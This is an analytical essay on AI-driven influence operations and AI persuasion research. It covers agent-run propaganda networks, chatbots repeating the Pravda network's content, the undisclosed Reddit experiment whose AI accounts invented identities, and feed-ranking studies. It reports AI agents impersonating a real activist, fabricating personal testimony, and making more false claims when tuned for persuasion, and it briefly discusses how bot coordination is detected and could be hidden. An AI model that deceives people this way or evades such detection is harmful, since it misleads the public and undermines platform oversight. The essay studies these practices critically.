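The Iranian opposition group went further, with members sharing an AI agent whose lasting memory files included lists of approved sources and ways to avoid detection. In one case the agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a human committee still approved material, so the operation would probably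 not meet the requirement of minimal human oversight.

In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on campaigns that seem closer to the definition of a swarm. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a shortened version of that report, cites unnamed American officials and security researchers who described hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts and posted from them on their own, using Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. American officials called this one of the first known cases in which agents built on such models handled almost the whole process. The campaigns were still relatively crude, according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026).

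The Iranian campaign's accounts had nearly 80,000 followers and posed as ordinary Americans who shared memes and criticised Republicans. They appear to be a network of 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers whose removal Meta announced in August. Meta said the operators used AI for some of their content, but did not mention agents. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited", and that none of the journalists and politicians the operators approached had agreed to collaborate (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026).

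Both descriptions could be accurate. American officials may have seen the software behind the accounts, or further accounts on X and TikTok, where Meta has no access. But the public evidence for the campaign's autonomy comes from unnamed sources and is much weaker than the evidence for its audience. In the report that disclosed the network, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale.

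Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Israeli company IntelEye, said that it bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the *NYT*. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek said they had little success. IntelEye calls this defensive research and denies running influence campaigns. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test but also with an attempt to inflame an argument. If nine in ten accounts failed, the agents' conversational skill was probably not the main limit.

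### The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

Some propaganda may be intended for machines to read. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of hundreds of Russia-backed websites. Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* cites an estimate by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, that the network published over 3.6 million stories in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. NewsGuard also questioned chatbots and found that they regularly repeated the network's propaganda.

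Vinci, a former CIA officer, concludes that the network exists to influence language models. Mako likewise describes the flood of Russian articles as designed for training data. This may well be right, but the fact that a chatbot repeats a claim doesn't show why someone published it. Operators who wanted to fill search results, or to impress their funders with volume, might build much the same websites.

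The claim can reach a chatbot's answer if a developer included the articles in the model's training text, or if the chatbot finds them in a web search while composing its answer. A search can bring in the propaganda without any change to the model. If nobody else has written about an invented scandal, a search for it will return mostly the propaganda articles.

A case from the 2026 American midterm elections fits the second explanation better. On 20 October, a probably AI-generated video appeared that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. By 2 November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods. A claim is unlikely to enter training data and reach a finished product within thirteen days, so the tools most likely found it online.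 Researchers could test the two explanations by asking a model the same questions with web search on and off.

The measured rate of false answers also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 30% of answers to questions about the claims the network promotes most, and one in 10,000 questions from ordinary users is about those claims. Then only 3 in 100,000 answers contain the falsehood, though at a billion questions a day that would still be 30,000 false answers a day. A test built around known propaganda would give the 30% figure, while a sample of ordinary conversations would give 3 in 100,000, so people who cite different figures may not disagree. Neither figure shows how many users believed the answer.

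### Production and persuasion

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes the use of AI to produce propaganda from the propaganda's effect on its audience. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question. The exposed cases support the claim about production fairly well. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, also find that AI has sped up production and increased its scale. They recall that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated.

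Producing more content has no effect if nobody sees it. If the French agency had published 80,000 articles instead of 8,913, but only its own accounts had shared them, it would still have persuaded nobody. Even high view counts don't necessarily mean that an operation had influence. OpenAI (2025) examined an operation whose YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, showed about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

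Producing more content can indirectly help an operator persuade people, because it gives the operator more attempts. If each story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting into a national newspaper, an operator who publishes 10 stories has about a 1% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 stories, the chance is 63%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the stories all come from the same websites and editors have learned to ignore those sites. Still, a long run of failures does not prove that the next attempt will fail.

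Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative propaganda* that experiments had supported the concern in principle, but that it had been hard to establish how useful AI was to real propagandists. Experiments can measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to see a message, as the undisclosed Reddit study in the next section tried to do. An investigator who finds an operation afterwards has no randomly assigned comparison group, because real audiences choose what they follow. People who follow an anti-Republican meme account, for example, were probably not strong Republican supporters beforehand.

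Belief may also be the wrong outcome to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) describe a study that traced invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign to social media and Google searches. They write that Russian operations now try mainly to change what people talk about. Searches are better evidence of attention than view counts, which bots can inflate, but they are poor evidence of belief because people may look up an accusation to check whether it is false.

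### How coordination gives accounts away

The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that detection software could not tell the fox8 accounts from human ones, but their pattern of coordination revealed them. The timing and connections of 1,000 accounts can expose them as bots even when each post looks human.

Timing helped to expose the French agency. On 11 September 2025, its supposedly independent websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. If three unconnected newsrooms each published one article on the same subject at a random moment of the same day, the chance of all three appearing within three minutes would be about 1 in 77,000. For four newsrooms, it would be about 1 in 28 million.

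Real newsrooms aren't that independent, since they receive the same press releases and often publish when an embargo ends. An investigator who compares thousands of sites will also find some striking coincidences. But Anthropic had other evidence. The sites shared a hosting setup that led back to one operator account, their addresses were registered within a ten-week period, and most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025.

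A swarm could easily vary its timing. To hide the other links, its operator would need separate hosting, payments, devices and internet connections, which cost money and leave their own traces. Some operators try this. Meta's investigators found an Iranian network, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, that kept separate devices for different brands and held accounts in reserve. Meta concludes that detection by behaviour remains effective against operations that use AI, and notes that it found the networks it removed through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis. But to know how effective the method is, Meta would also need to know how many networks it missed.

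### Which operations are missing

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 crude operations and 20 careful ones are running, and investigators catch half of the crude ones but only 5% of the careful ones. They will expose 40 crude operations and one careful one, so careful operations make up a fifth of the total but only about 2% of those exposed. Menczer suspects that fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg" because a more competent programmer would have filtered out the refusals.

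AI companies can monitor their own services, but they cannot see how operators use models that they download and run on private computers. The agent campaigns that American officials described used such models. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore see mostly operators who are careless, or who want the best available model badly enough to risk a ban.

The method ecologists use to count fish could give a rough idea of how many operations have been missed. If one company finds 20 operations and another finds 15, with five in common, the second company has found a quarter of the first one's cases. If it also finds a quarter of all operations, there are about 60 in total. But the calculation requires independent searches, and these companies exchange tips, as they did over the Kenyan marketer and the Burke Institute. Tips increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate would also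 leave out any operations that neither company could ever see, putting it further below the true total.

Other selection effects skew the sample in different directions. Anthropic publishes its most notable and novel cases, which probably makes typical misuse look more sophisticated than it is. Popular operations attract journalists and investigators, so operations with large audiences may be overrepresented among exposed cases. But companies stop some operations before they have had time to find an audience, and the low ratings of those cases reflect only what the operators had achieved by then.

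Operations that stay hidden may not be effective either. To change what a large population thinks, a campaign has to reach many people, some of whom will report it, argue with it or look into who is behind it. An operator can reduce the risk of exposure by posting less or staying in small groups, but will usually reach fewer people. The operations most likely to be both hidden and effective are therefore those with a small target, such as a town council, a professional association or one activist's contacts on Telegram.

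## The undisclosed AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Investigators who expose an influence operation can rarely tell whether its posts changed anyone's mind. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried to find out by running their own operation. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used accounts that posted AI-written comments to argue with people on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. After a public outcry, they decided not to publish a full paper, so their results come from an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

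### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, a user posts an opinion and others argue against it. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), a study of the forum, people who post there accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a "delta" (Δ) and explains what changed. A bot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard.

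The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It randomly assigned each of the others to one of three conditions:

- Generic: language models received only the title and text of the post.
- Personalised: the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
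- Community-aligned: the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. This is optimisation pressure on a small scale. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for video titles, the best of 16 drafts would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average draft. But the score reflects the judge's opinion, which is only a proxy for the poster's.

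The accounts were not a swarm, because a researcher reviewed every comment. The study also tested how well a single account can persuade someone, not whether many accounts can create false agreement.

### The delta rates

The table gives the share of AI comments that earned a delta and how that share ranks among individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. "Experts" are the users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

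| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

News reports gave different totals. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8%. The rates in the table come from a smaller set of 478 posts, which remained after the researchers excluded deleted posts from the 1,061 their accounts had commented on. If the three groups were about equal in size, only about 70 of the comments on those 478 posts earned a delta. The remaining deltas may have come from deleted posts or from users other than the original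 poster, who can also award them.

Discarding more than half the posts could have inflated the rates, for example if people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts. If every deleted post had been a failure, the average AI rate would have been about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. However, counting deleted posts the same way might also lower the human rate.

Only the comparisons between the three AI conditions were randomised. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but with groups of this size the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +10 points. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that profiling the posters helped. The community-aligned replies did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, and the 95% interval for that difference narrowly excludes zero. Imitating the forum's winning comments may have made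 the replies less persuasive, or the mixture of three models that wrote the generic replies may have been better than GPT-4o alone.

The comparison with people is weaker. The human rate covers every top-level comment, including hastily written ones. The percentiles partly address this, since few experienced users matched the best AI conditions. The researchers also adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared. But people chose which posts to answer, while software chose posts for the AI accounts, and no adjustment can fully correct for that. The researchers wrote that the personalised rate was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, a strong conclusion to draw from so few deltas.

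A larger problem is that every post in the experiment received an AI reply. Suppose an AI account makes a good argument after 15 minutes, and a human would have made the same argument after 40. The account earns the delta, but the poster would have changed their mind anyway. To measure how many minds the accounts changed, the researchers would have had to leave a random selection of posts without an AI reply, then compare how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

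A delta also doesn't necessarily mean that someone has abandoned an opinion. In the abstract's example, a poster thinks that teachers of in-demand subjects should be paid more, and awards a delta for being shown "factors that I previously ignored". Nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the persuaded users may have been bots themselves.

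### Invented lives

Many of the accounts claimed experiences they could not have had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. About 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience, and about 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. However, those studies covered other discussions, so the topics may explain part of the difference.

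The false identities make the delta rates harder to interpret, because the AI accounts may have outperformed human users partly by inventing better testimony. A shelter worker's account of how a policy affects victims is a kind of evidence, and a sensible reader gives it weight. Some human users surely lie too, but an honest one can't offer relevant personal experience on every topic. Comparing the deltas of comments with and without a false identity would give some indication of how much this mattered, but the released comments aren't labelled by condition, so nobody can check whether the personalised replies relied on invented identities more than the others.

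### Detection, objections and outcome

The researchers report that no user ever suggested that their comments were AI-generated, but Reddit's own systems did better. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a spokesperson quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* said the company had identified most of them before the researchers revealed the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company hadn't known about the study. Both statements can be true, because a platform can recognise an account as fake without knowing who runs it. Reddit's success also depends on how early it removed the accounts, which together posted well over a thousand comments.

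The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, objected that the experiment broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, profiled people without their consent and switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without a new ethics review. The researchers also lied in their instructions to the profiling model, writing that the users had given informed consent and that the model therefore need not worry about ethics or privacy.

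Outside researchers agreed with much of this. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still do its job if members suspect they are arguing with bots. That suspicion would also harm people who never encountered one of the experiment's accounts.

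The researchers argued that the posters had asked for counterarguments, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked each comment for harm. That check seems to have been lenient, as The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had instead tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids the deception, but it can't show how people respond when they believe they are talking to a person.

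Responsibility for the experiment is unclear. A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but described the risks as minimal and the findings as important. The university also told the press that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The researchers apologised and stopped using the data, so peer reviewers will probably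 never examine the results.

### Controlled experiments

Experiments with informed volunteers provide stronger evidence. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

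Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible shifted average agreement by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. These are averages on a scale, so a shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, a gain far too small for the Reddit experiment to have detected. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant benefit from tailoring messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring or from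 interaction, so the advantage of conversation is less settled. One earlier trial, which Jaidka and Ahmed cite, did find that personal information made a model more persuasive in debates. Overall, there is less support for the popular fear that a machine finds each person's weak spot than for the possibility that it gives everyone a long list of arguments.

Replies that list many claims also tend to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. When the researchers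 did tell a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason those claims persuade people.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found in a *Nature* study that short conversations with AI also moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Voters may be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because they often know the candidates well. Science News covered the study in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

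*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders using a better design than the Reddit experiment. It randomly assigned participants to chat with an AI or a person, in 18,978 conversations overall. Most of the human persuaders could win large cash prizes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted participants' attitudes, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

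| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Debaters returning after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
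| AI | Instruction to supply information | About 13 points |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from volume more than eloquence. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

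Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A lasting change of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a campaign had such conversations with enough people.

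### People who can scroll past

Reaching enough people is the difficult part. The participants in these experiments had volunteered and were paid. Payment doesn't fully explain why they stayed, since those in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and keep the fee, yet continued for seven on average. But they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone scrolling through a feed on the bus.

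Suppose the developer who wants a car park has AI accounts invite every resident of the town to a private chat. If 1% accept and their support rises by 10 points, average support in the town rises by 0.1 points. A 200-word post is less persuasive, with an effect of about 7 points on paid readers in the 2025 study. But it would raise average support slightly more than the chats if 1.5% of residents read it to the end and responded as the paid readers did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so reach can matter more than skill in mass persuasion.

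The Reddit experiment is more informative about reach than about persuasion. Posters read long comments from AI accounts without being paid to, and sometimes rewarded them. In addition to deltas, the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. However, people who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them and come back to read the replies. Elsewhere, a stranger's argument first has to appear on someone's screen, which on most large platforms depends on a ranked feed.

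## What ranked feeds do to attention and opinion

To test what ranked feeds do to people, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the usual ranking. Their study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, took place during the 2020 American election, in collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms.

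Switching people from a ranked to a chronological feed cut their time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. Both groups were above average, evidently because the volunteers were heavy users.

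The content they saw also changed. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, but posts from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6% of the feed, rose by 69%. Even so, the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, researchers removed reshared posts, which cut political news in the feed by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their attitudes did not change significantly. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, and their estimates were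 precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. The project's leaders suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people also get information elsewhere. Another possibility is that losing a ranked feed affects people differently from first getting one. The experiment tested only the loss, because the participants were already used to a ranked feed.

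### Turning the ranking on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one that also included posts from strangers, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used, and then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people. 76% had started on the ranked feed and the rest on the chronological one.

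The design amounts to two experiments. The first compares people who stayed on the chronological feed with those who switched from it to the ranked feed, among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed. The second compares people who stayed on the ranked feed with those who switched to the chronological one, among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the raw results for all four groups. The second row shows the average share of a set of Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, that participants also prioritised.

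| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelenskyy | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

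Switching on the ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and Republican policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

Switching the ranking off changed none of the measured attitudes. The estimated effect on the combined index was 0.02 standard deviations, and its published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching the ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12, far outside that interval.

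The difference between the two groups seems real. If the effect were fully reversible, the two estimates should add up to about zero, but they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. This check is needed because both estimates are uncertain, so a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ.

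Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other one. The combined estimates were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. People may hold these loyalties more firmly than opinions about a current investigation or a foreign president, and seven weeks is a short time for them to change.

Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years of exposure could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. In the table, people new to the ranking gave almost the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along. If the effect kept growing for years, the long-term users' opinions should have shifted much further. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits a one-off shift better than a steady drift.

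### What the ranking promoted

To see how the feeds differed, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
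| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The biggest political change was that news organisations' share fell by more than half. Conservative content gained more than liberal content, but the ranked feed still had about twice as much liberal content, which is unsurprising in a sample where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one. The claim that the algorithm promotes conservative content therefore describes the change between feeds, and doesn't mean that most of what people saw was conservative.

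Greater exposure to conservative posts doesn't easily explain the change in opinion when the figures are split by party. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political content among Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and Independents. Yet the change in opinion seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and Independents. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, but the pattern suggests that the same material persuades people who are already sympathetic and has little effect on those who aren't. It could also mean that particular accounts mattered more than the overall share of conservative posts.

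### Why turning it off might not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people start following accounts the ranked feed shows them and keep following them after the ranking is gone. For example, a reader who follows 100 accounts that each post once a day might use the ranked feed and start following five activists it shows, who each post ten times a day. If the reader then switches to the chronological feed, the activists will have written a third of its 150 daily posts. A chronological feed doesn't favour the other 100 accounts, so a few busy new ones can fill much of it.

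The evidence fits this account. People the researchers switched to the ranking were 0.17 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not significantly more likely to follow liberal ones. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts would also have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

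This would explain the results from Facebook and Instagram. Participants had spent years on ranked feeds, and after the researchers changed the order of posts, they still followed the accounts they had picked up in that time. It also fits experiments in which people deactivated their accounts and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, deactivation seemed to lower support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

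The explanation is plausible but unproven. No participant had the ranking switched on and then off again, so nobody observed the same people keeping both the accounts and the opinions. New opinions might also last without the new follows, because people don't usually abandon a view when they stop hearing the argument for it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by switching people to the ranking, returning them to the chronological feed, and then removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

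The other weak point is the group that started on the chronological feed. They were only 24% of the sample and had chosen it over the default ranked feed. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%), and used X more often and more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits. But people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them may also react differently when it does, and no survey question measured that.

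Many of these users had probably also used the ranked feed before they turned it off. If so, the experiment measured the effect of returning to it. It is a little odd that a second exposure did so much if the effects of the first last as long as the theory implies. Perhaps the earlier exposure was brief, or came before X changed owners and changed its code. The ideal test would randomise the feed that new users get on their first day, which probably only the platform could do.

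About 85% of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time, so the figures slightly understate the effect of using it. The results apply to active American users in summer 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before the sale, so the lean to the right can't be attributed to Musk's ownership alone.

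The findings from X and from Meta are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that Facebook's ranking once had the same effect as X's. Facebook's ranking might have pushed in several directions at once, or it might never have had much political effect.

### Changing one kind of post

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed how many hostile political posts people saw. Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of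 these features counted as hostile.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. Some participants then had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts added from other participants' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the experiment.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
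|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved or added per day, average | 85 | 11 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Both changes in warmth went in the expected direction, though both intervals come close to zero. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

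Adding 11 posts a day had about as much effect as removing 85. One possible explanation is that people soon stop reacting to hostile posts when they see many of them, but respond to unfamiliar ones taken from other people's feeds. The estimates are too imprecise to tell. Adding posts is also the closest these experiments come to what a swarm's operator would want to do. But the researchers could put posts directly into people's feeds, whereas an operator would first have to get them past the platform's ranking.

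This work does not necessarily contradict the Meta study, although an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain describes it as a direct challenge. The chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and it was not designed to target hostility between parties. A crude change to the whole feed can leave overall polarisation unchanged even if some of the posts in it affect polarisation.

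Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and conclude that a platform could reduce hostility at little cost to its business. But their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest drop in these measures. It also covered only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds had at least 5% political content. Participants answered the last survey the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the extra warmth lasted.

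### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more people, more platforms and a longer period. They invited other researchers to submit alternative rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. The main sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 who kept each platform's normal ranking.

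| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people took positions unusual for their side | Not significant |
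| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

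Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would be about 1%. All five rankings also moved polarisation in the same direction. The effect is therefore probably real, but very small, and its exact size is uncertain.

Both research teams compare their results with the slow rise of affective polarisation in the United States. Piccardi and colleagues found that warmth towards the other party increased by 2.1 points on a scale of 100, which they equate with about three years of that rise. Stray and colleagues used a different measure, the gap between feelings about the two parties. It narrowed by 1.5 points, which they equate with about two and a half years. The changes sound more impressive in years than in points because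 the yearly rise has been only about 0.6 points.

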